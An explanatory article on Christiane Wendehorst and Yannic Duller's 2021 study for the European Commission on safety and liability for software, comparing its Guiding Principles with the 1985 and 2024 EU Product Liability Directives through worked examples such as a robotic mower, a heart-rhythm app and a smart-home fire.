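# Safety and Liability Related Aspects of Software: Christiane Wendehorst's 2021 Study for the European Commission

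## What is the study, and what law did it examine?

*Safety and Liability Related Aspects of Software* (2021) is a 99-page legal study by Christiane Wendehorst and Yannic Duller of the University of Vienna. The European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, commissioned the study and published it in June 2021. It examines two branches of EU law, the rules on how safe a product must be before anyone may sell it and the rules on who pays when a product injures someone or damages their property. Legislators wrote much of this law before software ran cars, heating systems and medical devices, and Wendehorst and Duller examined how well the old rules fit. They treat AI as one kind of software among others.

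The study was that broad, according to the University of Vienna's *Presentation of the study on “Safety and Liability Related Aspects of Software”* (2020), because recent debate had concentrated on AI, robotics and the Internet of Things (everyday objects with a network connection), while EU law had yet to catch up with software as such. The announcement followed a workshop in Brussels on 23 October 2020, where Wendehorst presented a draft to about 30 senior Commission officials, chiefly from the departments for digital policy, justice and the internal market. The officials apparently liked it, though the only source for this is the research team's own university. Duller, a member of the team, had earlier been a trainee at the Commission.

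The plan was to finish the study in November and publish it before the end of the year, but publication slipped by six months, which has left some confusion about the date. Geistfeld, Karner and colleagues, in the *Preface* to a later reprint, say the manuscript was completed in November 2020, which is presumably why Commission documents cite the study as a work of 2020. The Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general regulation of AI systems, on 21 April 2021 (Wendehorst 2022, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*), so Wendehorst and Duller had done most of their work before the proposal.

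The reprint came out in November 2022, with only minor editorial changes, in Geistfeld, Karner and colleagues' *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Software*, published by De Gruyter. In that book, it follows a comparative study of how tort law, the law of compensation for harm outside any contract, deals with AI in EU countries and the United States.

### Safety law and liability law

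Safety law sets the conditions for putting a product on the market, so it applies before anything goes wrong. The European Commission's *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gives a useful outline of how it works. Machinery, radio equipment, medical devices and other goods have their own EU legislation. The General Product Safety Directive required consumer products to be safe even where no special law covered them. National authorities police the market, and a producer who discovers a danger after the sale must inform them immediately and act on it. Authorities can act before anyone exploits a weakness in a product. Iceland, for instance, used the EU's rapid alert system to warn about a children's smart watch so insecure that a stranger could use it to reach the child wearing it.

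Liability law applies when someone has suffered a loss and a court must decide whether somebody else has to bear it. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), which accompanied the proposal to replace the 1985 Directive, treats liability law and product safety law as complementary, because a producer who expects to pay for injuries has a reason to sell safe goods. But EU product safety legislation has no liability rules of its own for manufacturers, so a victim has to rely on other law. Apart from contract law, there are three main options.

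| Route to compensation | Who is liable | What the victim must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Fault-based liability, under national law | Anyone who acted wrongfully or carelessly: a producer, a service provider, an owner, a user | The damage, the other person's fault, and the causal link |
| Strict liability for dangerous things, under national law | Typically the owner or keeper of the thing, such as a car | The damage, and that the thing caused it |
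| The 1985 Directive, under EU law | The producer or importer, and in some cases the supplier | The damage, a defect in the product, and the causal link |

Fault-based liability has the widest reach, covering services, business property and, in some countries, purely financial loss or discrimination. The victim normally has to prove fault, meaning intent or negligence, because in Wendehorst's account fault is what justifies moving a loss from the person who suffered it to the person who caused it. This can be difficult, since the victim may have to show what somebody did wrong inside a company years earlier, without access to the company's files. Some national rules make this easier by presuming fault unless the defendant disproves it.

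Strict liability for dangerous things exists because a car or an aircraft can do serious harm even when everyone is careful and nothing is broken. National laws differ. In Germany the keeper of a car is strictly liable, while Malta relies on fault for road accidents and Spain relies on it for property damage in such accidents, according to the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies' *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019). The group found no special regime for most networks of digital devices, such as smart homes. Someone harmed by a malfunctioning smart home could rely only on fault-based liability, the 1985 Directive, and perhaps a contract.

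### The 1985 Directive

The core rule of the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985) is that a producer is liable for damage caused by a defect in his product. If a robotic lawnmower runs over a neighbour's foot, the neighbour can claim without having bought the mower or showing that the producer was careless. But he must prove the injury, the defect, and that the defect caused the injury.

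The Commission calls this strict liability because fault is irrelevant. Wendehorst prefers to reserve that term for regimes in which causation is nearly enough, and she classes product liability as "defect liability". Her label is more informative, because the neighbour doesn't have to prove that the producer was at fault but still has to prove that the mower was defective.

A *product* is any movable thing, including one that forms part of another movable or of a building. Electricity also counts. Unprocessed farm produce did not count until 1999, when the European Parliament and Council of the European Union amended the definition. The definition does not mention software. A robotic mower is obviously a product, but it is doubtful whether an app that its owner downloads separately is a "movable" at all. The regime does not cover services, although the EU's Court of Justice has applied it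 to defective products used in providing a service.

Under Article 6 of the 1985 Directive, a product is *defective* when it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect. The court considers all the circumstances, including how the producer presented the product, what use he could reasonably expect, and when he put it into circulation. It applies the expectations of the public at large rather than those of the victim. A product that is safe but works poorly, such as a mower that cuts grass unevenly, is a matter for sales law. A product is also not defective merely because a better model comes out later.

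The term *producer* is deliberately broad so that the victim can find someone to sue. It covers the maker of the finished product, the maker of a component or raw material, any company that puts its own brand on the product, and anyone who imports it into the EU for business. If none of these can be found, the supplier is liable unless it names the producer or its own supplier within a reasonable time. If several of them are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the full amount from any one of them.

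The *damage* that a victim can recover is narrower than under national fault rules. It covers death, personal injury, and damage to property that people ordinarily use privately and that the victim mainly used that way. Damage to the defective product itself is excluded, as is damage to a company car. Property damage must also exceed 500 ECU (the forerunner of the euro), now EUR 500. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (2018) records that national legislators interpreted this threshold differently. Some allowed the victim to recover the full amount once the damage exceeded EUR 500, while France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain deducted EUR 500 from the amount recovered. The owner of a ruined bicycle worth EUR 800 would recover EUR 800 under the first reading and EUR 300 under the second.

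The victim has three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the producer's identity. Their rights end ten years after the producer put that particular item into circulation, regardless of what they knew, unless they have already sued.

A producer can still avoid liability by proving one of six defences, two of which matter most for software. The *later-defect defence* applies if the defect probably did not exist when the producer put the product into circulation. The producer could argue this if the mower left the factory in good order and a bad update ruined it three years later. The *development risk defence* covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge available when the product was put into circulation. Countries may remove this second defence, and Finland and Luxembourg did so for all products,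 while France, Hungary and Spain did so for particular kinds, such as medicines in Hungary. The remaining defences cover products that the producer never put into circulation, products made and distributed outside any business, defects that result from complying with mandatory regulations, and components whose defect is due to the design of the larger product.

The date a product is put into circulation bears on whether it is defective, sets the reference point for both main defences, and starts the ten-year limit on claims. Relying on a single date makes sense for a toaster, but less so for software that its maker rewrites every month.

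### What the Commission already knew

The Commission had doubts about the 1985 Directive well before Wendehorst and Duller's study. Its 2018 evaluation of the Directive, the first full one, covered 2000 to 2016. A contractor traced 798 claims in national courts, of which about 60% succeeded. Rejected claims usually failed for lack of proof. In 32% of rejections the claimant could not prove the defect, and in another 21% the causal link. The much-debated development risk defence accounted for 4% of rejections.

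There was very little evidence on digital products. The contractor found one relevant case, in Bulgaria, where a man lost data on a faulty external hard disk and claimed about EUR 800. His claim failed because he could not prove that the data had been on the disk. In a public consultation that drew replies from only 113 people and organisations, 58% of consumers and 45% of producers thought the Directive was problematic or uncertain for some products, such as those on which users install software after purchase.

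The Commission has since interpreted that single Bulgarian case in two ways. In 2018 it said that data were lacking and that there did not seem to have been many incidents in which the Directive could not apply. By 2022 it was citing the same case as partial evidence that the Directive was poorly suited to new technology. One lawsuit in seventeen years is weak evidence for either view, particularly as the case databases were incomplete and more disputes were settled by direct negotiation than in court. The Commission's legal conclusion in 2018 was firmer. It found that the definition of "product" was no longer as clear as it had been, with software as an example, and that some clarification might be needed.

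The Commission set up the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies in March 2018 and divided it into two parts. One dealt with the 1985 Directive and consisted largely of interested parties. According to Wendehorst, it never published an official report. The other, the New Technologies Formation, consisted mainly of academics, and Wendehorst was one of its sixteen members. After ten meetings and case studies ranging from autonomous cars to blockchains, the Expert Group concluded that national laws gave victims at least basic protection but could leave some without compensation they deserved.

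The study recommended that producers be strictly liable for defective products, whether digital or tangible. This liability should cover defects that appear after a product is put into circulation, as long as the producer still controls the updates, and the development risk defence should not be available. Where proving a defect would be disproportionately difficult or expensive, the producer should have to prove that there was none.

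Wendehorst and Duller repeatedly cite the Expert Group's report, so where the two works agree, they should not count as two independent opinions. The Expert Group's mandate covered only non-contractual liability and excluded safety rules, whereas Wendehorst and Duller examined safety and liability together.

### The study's structure

The first five of the study's seven sections contain the analysis. In the sixth, Wendehorst and Duller evaluate options for EU action in three fields, and in the seventh they give their key recommendations. The 20 Guiding Principles condense the findings of the first five sections into a form close to draft legislation, with numbered paragraphs and chapters. Their first chapter covers the role of software in safety and liability law, and the second covers a "dynamic concept" of software safety.

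In the text that Geistfeld and colleagues reprinted, the principles are recommendations to EU and national legislators, and guidance for courts where existing law leaves room for interpretation. Including courts matters in practice because a judge could bring software under the 1985 Directive by reading "movable" broadly, without waiting for an amendment.

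## Which gaps did the study find, and how would it close them?

### Is software a product?

Courts in different countries could disagree on whether to read "movable" broadly enough to include software. Austria and Belgium applied the 1985 Directive only to tangible things, according to the European Commission's 2022 impact assessment, and scholars had argued over the point for decades. BSA, a software industry association, thought the Directive covered software only if it was physically inside a product when the product went on the market, which would exclude every later update. But MedTech Europe, a medical technology association, and the manufacturer Siemens Healthineers thought the Directive already covered software that a company supplied separately.

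EU safety law had begun to cover software before liability law clearly did. Legislation already set requirements for software that serves as a medical device, and in 2021 the Commission proposed requirements for AI systems and for machinery safety components sold separately. A developer could therefore have a legal duty to make software safe and still argue, after an accident, that product liability did not apply. The Commission called this inconsistent, citing Wendehorst and Duller.

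Their remedy starts by defining software, in Principle 1, as digital content and digital services, as defined in Directive (EU) 2019/770, a law on consumer contracts. Digital content is any data produced and supplied in digital form, and digital services let people create, store, process, access or share such data. Wendehorst and Duller give two reasons for going well beyond the usual idea of software as a set of instructions. First, instructions and "mere data" can increasingly replace each other. A robotic mower might stay off the neighbour's lawn because its code detects the edge or because it follows an electronic map, and a wrong map can be as dangerous as wrong code. Second, software on the user's own device can do the same job as software on a company's server that the user reaches over the internet.

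The definition is so broad that it produces some odd results. Directive 2019/770 also covers e-books, so a first-aid e-book with a dangerous mistake would be software under Principle 1, while the printed edition would not. The principle has no exception for content that is dangerous only because someone believes it.

Principle 6 then extends product rules to standalone software. General product rules, such as the 1985 Directive, should cover it, whether legislators amend them or courts interpret them that way. Rules for particular kinds of goods should cover software that can do the same job as those goods. Where the law already treats made-to-order and mass-produced goods alike, it should also treat customised and off-the-shelf software alike, so that a supplier could not escape liability just by adapting its program for each customer.

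Wendehorst and Duller leave the method open, however. Principle 6 allows for new rules written specifically for software, which they say "may be the preferable option", so extending the 1985 regime may not have been their first choice.

Software companies objected to any such extension. BSA and Bitkom, a German digital industry association, told the Commission in 2021 that software providers cannot control how others use their software. The Commission replied that the same could be said of any component, which seems right. A brake pad manufacturer cannot control how people drive, yet the 1985 Directive makes it liable for defective pads. Software industry representatives also argued that a hardware manufacturer who has compensated a victim can recover the money from the software provider under their contract. Hardware manufacturers answered that software producers may insist on a contract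 that excludes their own liability.

### Who answers for the software in a physical product?

A mower manufacturer may rely on software that another company wrote and may have no access to its code. Principle 3 sets out two tests for when the manufacturer is still responsible for that software.

The producer has to ensure that software is safe, and is liable for it, if the software meets two conditions, even if a third party supplied it. First, the product must need the software to perform its functions, including those that the producer ascribes to the product and those that a user could reasonably expect from its nature and description. The software can run elsewhere, as long as the product depends on the connection. Second, the producer, or somebody within the producer's sphere, must have described the software as suitable for the product. In case of doubt, the law should presume that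 the producer did so.

Suppose a mower steers by a map from a separate company whose service is recommended on the mower's packaging. The map is wrong, and the mower runs over the neighbour's foot. Under Principle 3, the mower's producer is liable to the neighbour. If the packaging were vague about which maps to use, the presumption would help the neighbour.

Wendehorst and Duller wanted this approach to be consistent, as far as appropriate, with Directive (EU) 2019/771 on the sale of goods, which already has a category of goods with "digital elements". A buyer complaining about a faulty mower and a neighbour injured by it would then face similar rules on which software counts as part of the mower.

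Associations of car makers, car parts suppliers and domestic appliance makers reasonably complained to the Commission that it was unfair to impose no-fault liability on hardware producers alone. They said that manufacturers could not control third-party updates or an app that operates the product from the user's phone, and that liability should fall on whoever can best reduce the risk. Principle 3 would make manufacturers responsible for some of that software.

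But the hardware producer would not be the only one liable, because Principle 6 also makes the software's producer liable. The hardware producer also keeps some control by choosing which software to endorse. The presumption weakens that control, since a company that never considered a particular app may have to show that it did not recommend it.

### Add-on software that changes another product

Some software gives a product abilities that the product's maker never intended. For example, an app from an unrelated company could make the mower work at night and at twice its normal speed. Principle 4 applies to software that its producer intends people to load onto hardware, or combine with other software, in a way that changes how the hardware or other software works. It covers only cases that fall outside Principle 3.

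The app's producer becomes responsible for the safety of the combined product, but only where the app has altered how it works. The producer is responsible if the mower hits somebody because it was going too fast in the dark, but not if a blade comes loose because of a bad bolt.

Some products must also pass a conformity assessment before they go on sale, to show that they meet the legal safety requirements. Where the law requires one for the original product, the app's producer would have to carry it out as if the producer had put the combined product on the market.

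This would be hard on small developers. A two-person company might need technical information about the mower that only its manufacturer has, and Principle 4 includes no right to obtain it. The mower's manufacturer still has its own duties under Principle 5.

### What if nobody can tell which component failed?

A smart home may contain a smoke detector from one company, a hub from a second and a phone app from a third. If there is a fire and no alarm sounds, the victim must establish under the 1985 Directive that the particular producer they are suing is liable. A victim who can show only that something in the system failed may lose against all three companies.

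Principle 5(2) would make the producers of all the components that might have caused the harm jointly and severally liable, so that the victim could claim the full amount from any of them. It has three conditions:

- The producers market their components as being recommended to run together.
- It is clear that one of the components must have caused the harm in a way that triggers liability.
- It is unduly difficult for the victim to prove which one it was.

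Under the second condition, a victim who cannot show that any component was defective gets no help from Principle 5(2). Failure to prove a defect was the most common reason for rejected claims in the Commission's 2018 evaluation. The first condition also gives producers a reason to stop recommending one another's products, although many would lose sales by doing so, since compatibility helps to sell smart home devices.

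Principle 5(1) is meant to prevent such accidents. Software components must be safe in every digital environment where people will foreseeably run them, and producers of hardware and software must ensure that their products remain safe alongside other products. If a combination is dangerous, producers must warn users and take other appropriate action. If the risk is grave enough, and depending on who the users are, this can include technically blocking the components from running together. A manufacturer could abuse such a block to shut out competitors in the name of safety, so it matters a great deal how strictly authorities apply the condition that the block be necessary.

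### Users, updates and what happens after the sale

Wendehorst and Duller begin their "dynamic concept" of safety with the users. The 1985 Directive judges safety by reference to the public at large, but Principle 7 requires software to be safe for the people who will foreseeably use it, given the care, digital literacy and skill one can expect of them. These users include vulnerable groups and people for whom the producer did not intend the software. A company that sells a medication reminder for nurses would have to allow for the confused elderly patients who will install it too.

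Beyond the code itself, Principle 7 covers how a producer offers safety updates to users or imposes them. A small notice about an urgent update may be enough for a network engineer, but many other users will dismiss it and keep using a dangerous version. The producer could install the update automatically, but a bad update would then reach everyone at once. The principle also covers how far a product lets users run other software with it, so an open design could be a safety problem if the users are children.

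The 1985 rules have a serious weakness in how they treat software updates. The European Commission reported that the EU Agency for Cybersecurity had identified updates as the main cause of non-malicious security threats to IT systems. Failing to update is also dangerous, because an attacker could exploit an old vulnerability to make a machine injure its operator. EU sales law already requires businesses to provide updates, and other laws, including those on medical devices, require manufacturers to take corrective measures when a product is no longer safe. Yet the later-defect defence can protect a producer even when its own update caused the defect. Eurosmart, which represents the digital security industry, argued that the defence made no-fault liability meaningless for connected products.

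Principle 7(2) requires reasonable measures when nobody can make software safe for every group. The free sample of the reprint by Geistfeld and colleagues breaks off mid-sentence in this principle. The full study on the Commission's website contains Principles 8 to 20, the options for EU action, the key recommendations, and any more detailed rules on updates and on monitoring software after sale.

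### How much safety is enough?

These duties cost money, and Principle 2 sets out how much the law may require. Wendehorst and Duller want Europe to keep requiring that all products on the market be safe, including software. They think a precaution may be justified even if it costs more than the monetary value of the harm it prevents and any compensation the producer might have to pay.

*Safety and Liability Related Aspects of Software* mentions two standards for deciding how far to reduce a risk. ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", comes from British safety law and requires a company to keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. EU law on medical devices uses AFAP, "as far as possible", which requires the manufacturer to keep reducing a risk, regardless of cost, until a further reduction is impossible or would worsen the balance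 of medical benefits and risks.

Suppose a fault in an app will injure two people, each injury will require EUR 500,000 in compensation, and a repair costs EUR 1.5 million. A company that considered only money would leave the fault alone and save EUR 500,000. Under ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), it would probably have to repair the fault, because EUR 1.5 million is not grossly out of proportion to EUR 1 million. If the repair cost EUR 100 million, ALARP would probably not require it, but AFAP ("as far as possible") still would. AFAP also has a limit, which is reached when a further measure would not make the product safer overall. For example, a heart monitor that sounds an alarm at every flutter might never miss an emergency, but its users would soon ignore it.

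Wendehorst and Duller say the choice between the two standards should depend on the type and gravity of the risk, so a photo editor and an insulin pump need not meet the same one.

Principle 2 also protects software development from excessive regulation. The law has to take into account that people all over the world write software together, that some are volunteers and others large companies, and that anyone can distribute the result worldwide at almost no cost. None of the principles should be read as a call for disproportionate obstacles to that work, to open software development, or to Europeans' access to software from outside the EU. All the measures therefore need appropriate exceptions, for instance for open and distributed development. Alternatively, legislators could limit them to software above a certain level of risk or to producers above a certain size.

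This qualification applies to every other principle, so a two-person company might be exempt from the conformity assessment that seems so burdensome under Principle 4. But Principle 2 contains no thresholds, and a company's size is a poor guide to the danger its software poses. Two people can write an app that a million patients use. If an exception removed the developer's product liability, a patient injured by the app would again have to prove fault under national law.

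### A heart-rhythm app that stays silent

The European Commission took one of its examples from Wendehorst and Duller. In it, a medically approved smartwatch app is supposed to alert the user or a doctor when it recognises an irregular heartbeat. It fails to do so, and the user suffers an injury that early treatment would have prevented.

The user has a weak case under the 1985 rules. The app's producer will argue that an app is not a movable and therefore not a product. The watch's producer will say that the watch itself works, and can also raise the later-defect defence if the user downloaded the app after buying the watch. The user's chances are better if the app was already on the watch at the time of sale, because the watch as a whole then failed to provide the promised safety. Otherwise the user may have to prove fault. The Commission concluded that the app's producer could not be held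 liable under the 1985 Directive, a rather firm conclusion given that it also called the definition of "product" ambiguous.

Under the Guiding Principles, the app is a product in its own right (Principle 6), and its producer is liable if it is defective, whether the program analyses the heartbeat on the watch or on a server. The watch's producer may be liable too. If it advertised the watch as a heart monitor and recommended the app for that purpose, it is responsible for the app under Principle 3. If it sold an ordinary watch and the app turned it into a heart monitor, the app's producer is responsible under Principle 4 for how the combination performs as a monitor. If the fault might lie in either the watch's sensor or the app, both producers could be liable under Principle 5(2), provided they recommended the two for joint use.

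Even under Principles 1 to 6, the user would still have to show that an alarm would have made a difference. The app did not cause the irregular heartbeat, and the producer may argue that the user would have reached hospital too late anyway.

### A household robot with a new module

BEUC, the European consumer organisation, raised a case that the Commission also used. The owner of a household robot downloads a software module from another company and adds it to the robot. For example, the module might let the robot carry hot pans, and the robot might then spill boiling water on a guest.

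Under the 1985 Directive, the robot's producer can argue that the robot was safe when it left the factory and that any defect arrived later, with the module. The module's producer can argue that software is not a product. If a court accepts both arguments, neither company is liable under the Directive, even though everybody agrees that the robot injured the guest.

The principles close that gap, but who is liable depends on how the two companies presented their products and on what the robot's producer could foresee.

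| Situation | Who is responsible under the principles |
|---|---|
| The robot needs the module for a function its producer advertised, and its producer described the module as suitable | The robot's producer (Principle 3), and the module's producer for its own software (Principle 6) |
| The module gives the robot a function that its producer never advertised and users would not expect | The module's producer, for the safety of the robot as far as that function is concerned (Principle 4) |
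| The robot's producer could foresee that the combination would be dangerous, but neither warned users nor took other appropriate action | The robot's producer as well (Principle 5(1)) |
| Both producers recommended joint use, one component must have been at fault, and the guest cannot reasonably prove which | Both producers, each for the full amount (Principle 5(2)) |

The later-defect defence does not appear in any of these four principles. But a legislator who adopted Principle 3 would have to limit that defence too. Otherwise, the robot's producer could escape its Principle 3 liability for a third party's module by arguing that the module was supplied after the robot was sold.

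## How far does the revised Product Liability Directive follow the study?

The 2024 Directive matches Wendehorst and Duller's central recommendation: Article 4(1) lists software among the products whose makers are liable without fault. It is harder to establish that the study led to this change, since many others were asking for it by 2022.

### Three footnotes

The best evidence of influence is the 2022 impact assessment in which the European Commission justified its proposal for the new directive. Three of its 336 footnotes cite the study. The first supports the argument that it is inconsistent to give software providers safety duties while leaving their liability unclear. The second credits the study for the example of the heart-rhythm app. The third, in an annex on psychological harm, supports the Commission's statement that medically diagnosed psychological damage generally counts as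 personal injury but mere stress or anxiety does not. The Commission also cites a textbook and an interview with an association of personal injury lawyers for this point.

All three points appear in the 2024 Directive, which covers standalone software (and so the app) and counts "medically recognised" psychological damage as personal injury. But the study was not one of the Commission's main sources. For earlier analyses of the 1985 Directive's digital shortcomings, the assessment cites the Commission's own papers and the Expert Group's report. Most of its evidence came from two contractors' studies, one by EY, Technopolis and VVA for the 2018 evaluation and one by CSES, Wavestone and CSIL for the assessment, which included interviews with 80 people and organisations.

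The Expert Group, the consumer organisation BEUC and several legal scholars also wanted software covered. So did all seven member states that expressed a view at a Commission workshop in February 2022. The Commission would probably have proposed covering software even without the study.

Wendehorst could also influence the directive as scientific director of the European Law Institute, a non-profit organisation in Vienna that drafts proposals for European law. According to the Institute's *European Commission's Proposal for a Revised Product Liability Directive* (2023), she wrote the tentative draft from which a working group developed the Institute's model directive. The Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) claims that its work "visibly inspired and informed" both the Commission's proposal and the final text.

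The Institute is judging its own influence here, and it says it shared much of the work informally, which makes the claim hard to check. The Commission sent its impact assessment to an internal review board in March 2022, and the Institute did not approve its model directive until July. The model may have affected the wording of the proposal, but it probably came too late to affect which software the proposal covered. One of the Institute's earlier papers, by Christian Twigg-Flesner, also has "Guiding Principles" in its title, but it is separate from the study's 20 principles.

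### Which software should the law cover?

The European Commission considered three options, each including the one before it.

Option 1a covered software and digital services that a physical product needs to operate. The product's manufacturer would be liable for them, including for updates and for unreasonably failing to provide a security update. The software's provider would be liable too, like the maker of any other component.

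Option 1b added all other software that affects safety, both add-ons, such as a new module for a household robot, and standalone products, such as medical software. The robot's manufacturer could still use the later-defect defence if the add-on was outside its control. This option also covered the cost of restoring digital property, such as files wiped from a hard drive.

Option 1c also covered software that affects fundamental rights, such as a recruitment program that discriminates. Victims could claim compensation, including for emotional harm, for discrimination, invasion of privacy and data protection breaches.

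The Commission chose option 1b, which is close to what Principles 4 and 6 require. It estimated the extra yearly amounts, in millions of euros, as follows:

| Option | Compensation to victims | Insurance premiums | Legal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: software a product needs | 0.07–14.47 | 1.21–2.41 | 0.41–1.02 |
| 1b: all safety-relevant software | 0.15–22.13 | 4.35–8.69 | 1.12–2.75 |
| 1c: also software affecting fundamental rights | 0.17–47.70 | 6.55–13.10 | 1.83–4.50 |

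These figures are very rough. For option 1b, the highest estimate of compensation is almost 150 times the lowest, largely because the contractors assumed that the payment for a death could range from EUR 20,000 to EUR 1.5 million. They also had to guess the number of claims, which they put at 209 to 452 court cases a year in the whole EU, plus 1,255 to 3,165 out-of-court settlements.

The insurance estimate is easier to follow. Businesses in the EU paid about EUR 33.4 billion for general product liability insurance in 2021, and the contractors attributed 1–2% of that, or EUR 333–667 million, to strict liability under the 1985 Directive. They treated software developers as 10% of the affected industry and assumed that option 1b would raise developers' premiums by 10%. Developers would therefore pay an extra EUR 3.3–6.7 million a year, and makers of electronic devices would bear most of the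 remaining increase. The Commission also puts the number of software companies in Europe at more than a million, so the average company would pay roughly three to seven euros extra a year. This means either that the reform will hardly matter to most software companies or that the assumptions were too optimistic.

The estimate also leaves out compensation that uninsured companies would pay from their own funds. The Commission expected this amount to be small, but 31% of small enterprises had no liability insurance, compared with 15% of medium and large ones.

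The Commission's proposal combined option 1b with option 2a, which makes it easier to prove a claim and abolishes the EUR 500 threshold for property damage. Together they would add EUR 0.34–65.67 million in compensation, EUR 18.70–37.40 million in premiums and about EUR 1.5–3.8 million in legal costs. These totals come from the assessment's third annex, because the table in the main text that is supposed to show the combined figures repeats those for option 1b.

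The Commission rejected option 1c mainly for legal reasons, although the estimates suggested that it could have doubled the compensation for a few million euros more in premiums. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, already provides compensation for breaches, and discrimination has its own body of law. Insurers and businesses said that emotional harm was too subjective to predict or insure. Member states at the workshop generally agreed that product liability was the wrong place for fundamental rights risks, and even consumer organisations did not ask for discrimination to be included. The Commission left such claims to national fault-based liability, which the proposed AI Liability Directive was supposed to make easier to use.

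### What the industry said

Software companies had other objections besides their lack of control over how people use their products. In the European Commission's public consultation, the Software & Information Industry Association said that covering software would harm innovation. The security company Avast and the American Chamber of Commerce thought that doing so would ignore the specific characteristics of software and AI. Siemens argued that any damage would not affect people's health or property. But if Siemens is right, the new liability would cost software companies very little, because the directive covers little besides damage to health and property.

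Microsoft was worried about including too much software, such as a bank's facial recognition system or a program that rates borrowers. The Commission answered that option 1b would not cover these because they are not relevant to safety. The final text, however, includes "software" in the definition of a product without qualification. The list of compensable damage still excludes most claims about credit ratings, since a refused loan is neither an injury nor damage to property.

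Google and others preferred official guidance on the 1985 Directive to a new law. The Commission had already tried to produce such guidance. The part of the Expert Group that dealt with the directive was supposed to help draft it, but its members could not agree on how much software the directive covered. Guidance acceptable to everyone would have confirmed only that a manufacturer is liable for software already inside a product at the time of sale, leaving the status of updates and downloads unresolved.

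Despite these objections, about 68% of business respondents agreed that the directive should cover software that controls how a product works. But 65% opposed changing the legislation, perhaps because some thought the 1985 Directive already covered such software.

The Commission also refused to treat small companies differently, although Wendehorst and Duller had suggested in Principle 2 that legislators might limit some measures to larger producers. It argued, it seems rightly, that an injured person's compensation cannot depend on the company's size, and that buyers do not know whether a large or small company made a product.

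### The principles beside the 2024 Directive

The 2024 Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 Directive. Member states must write the new Directive into national law by the same date. The Commission's draft allowed twelve months from entry into force, and the final text allows about two years. Delays by member states would hurt victims, because a person generally cannot rely on a directive against a private company until national law implements it. Until then, courts can only interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows.

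Some of the passages that matter most for software are in the recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the articles. Recitals explain the articles and guide courts, but they are not rules. The comparison below covers only liability, because the study's proposals on safety law, such as conformity assessments for add-on software, fall outside the directive's scope.

| Subject | Guiding Principles | 2024 Directive | Result |
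|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone software | A product (6) | A product (Article 4(1)) | Matched |
| Online supply | Covers software on a server and digital services generally (1) | Covers cloud software, but not services as such (Recitals 13 and 17) | Narrowed |
| Data | Counts as software (1) | Information is not a product (Recital 13) | Narrowed |
| Other companies' software that a product needs | Producer is liable if it described the software as suitable, which the law presumes in case of doubt (3) | Manufacturer is liable if it supplied or integrated the software, or consented to this (Article 4(5)) | Narrowed |
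| Add-on software | Its producer answers for the effect on the other product (4) | Its manufacturer is liable if the software is defective | Largely matched |
| Products used together | Must stay safe in foreseeable combinations (5(1)) | Courts consider foreseeable effects of other products (Article 7(2)(d)) | Matched |
| Unidentified faulty component | All producers liable, on conditions (5(2)) | Left to national law | Absent |
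| Users | Everyone who will foreseeably use the software (7) | The public at large, and the needs of intended users (Article 7(2)(h)) | Narrowed |
| Updates | Part of the software's safety (7) | Manufacturer is liable for bad or missing updates under its control (Article 11(2)) | Matched |
| Open-source software | Appropriate exceptions (2) | Excluded if non-commercial (Article 2(2)) | Matched |

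The rule on updates is probably the most important change after the definition of a product. A manufacturer can generally still use the later-defect defence, but not for defects due to software, updates or related services that remain under its control, or to a lack of updates needed for safety. If a bad update ruins a robotic mower three years after the sale, its manufacturer can no longer escape liability by proving that the mower left the factory in good order. The European Law Institute adds that the same will usually apply to an AI system that becomes dangerous by learning after the sale, because the manufacturer designed it to learn.

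Control also determines when a manufacturer is liable for another company's software or for a "related service", a digital service the product needs to perform one of its functions. The 2024 Directive is clearly narrower than the study on this point. Under Recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent to another company's service merely by making the connection possible, recommending a brand or not forbidding the service.

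This could change the outcome for the mower whose packaging recommends a separate company's map service. The recommendation alone makes the mower's producer liable for a wrong map under Principle 3, but not under the 2024 Directive. The neighbour also can't rely on the presumption in Principle 3, so the hardware manufacturers who complained about being liable for other people's software got much of what they wanted.

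The study and the Directive differ less over users. Principle 7 clearly covers the medication reminder that a company sells to nurses but that confused elderly patients also install. Under the 2024 Directive, the patients are not the intended users, so their lawyer would have to argue from what the public at large is entitled to expect.

### The wrong map again

The Directive also differs from the study on data. Wendehorst and Duller counted data as software, whereas the EU legislator left "software" undefined, apparently on purpose, and excluded information in Recital 13, including the content of media files and e-books. Most organisations that responded to the Commission's consultation had wanted to cover software, but fewer than half had wanted to cover data or information as such.

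The neighbour's position therefore depends on how the map reached the mower. If the manufacturer installed the map at the factory, it is a component and the manufacturer is liable for the mower as a whole. If the mower receives its map continuously from an online service under the manufacturer's control, the map is part of a related service. Recital 17 gives a very similar example, the supply of traffic data to a navigation system.

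But if the owner buys a map file from an unrelated company and loads it himself, the map's seller will argue that it sold information, and the mower's manufacturer will argue that the file was outside its control. Recital 16 helps the seller because it states that digital files as such are not products, with an exception for digital manufacturing files, which contain the information needed to make a physical object. A court could reason that a mower's map also controls what a machine does, but the express exception for one kind of file suggests that other files are excluded. The neighbour's best argument may be that the mower should detect a foot regardless of which map it uses.

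Wendehorst and Duller would not have covered all data either. According to the European Law Institute's summary, their Principle 13 excludes risks that come only from content displayed to a person, such as advice in a video or an e-book. Principle 1 lacks this exception. A first-aid e-book with a dangerous mistake therefore falls outside both the study's proposal and the directive. However, the study would cover data that a machine acts on without anybody reading it, and the directive does not. The study's approach makes more sense, because nobody can spot a mistake in such data before the machine acts.

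### Three suspects and one fire

When no alarm sounds in the smart home, the fault may lie in the smoke detector, the hub or the phone app. The 2024 Directive keeps the rule that companies liable for the same damage each owe the full amount. But the rule applies only to companies whose liability the victim has established, and this victim cannot establish it.

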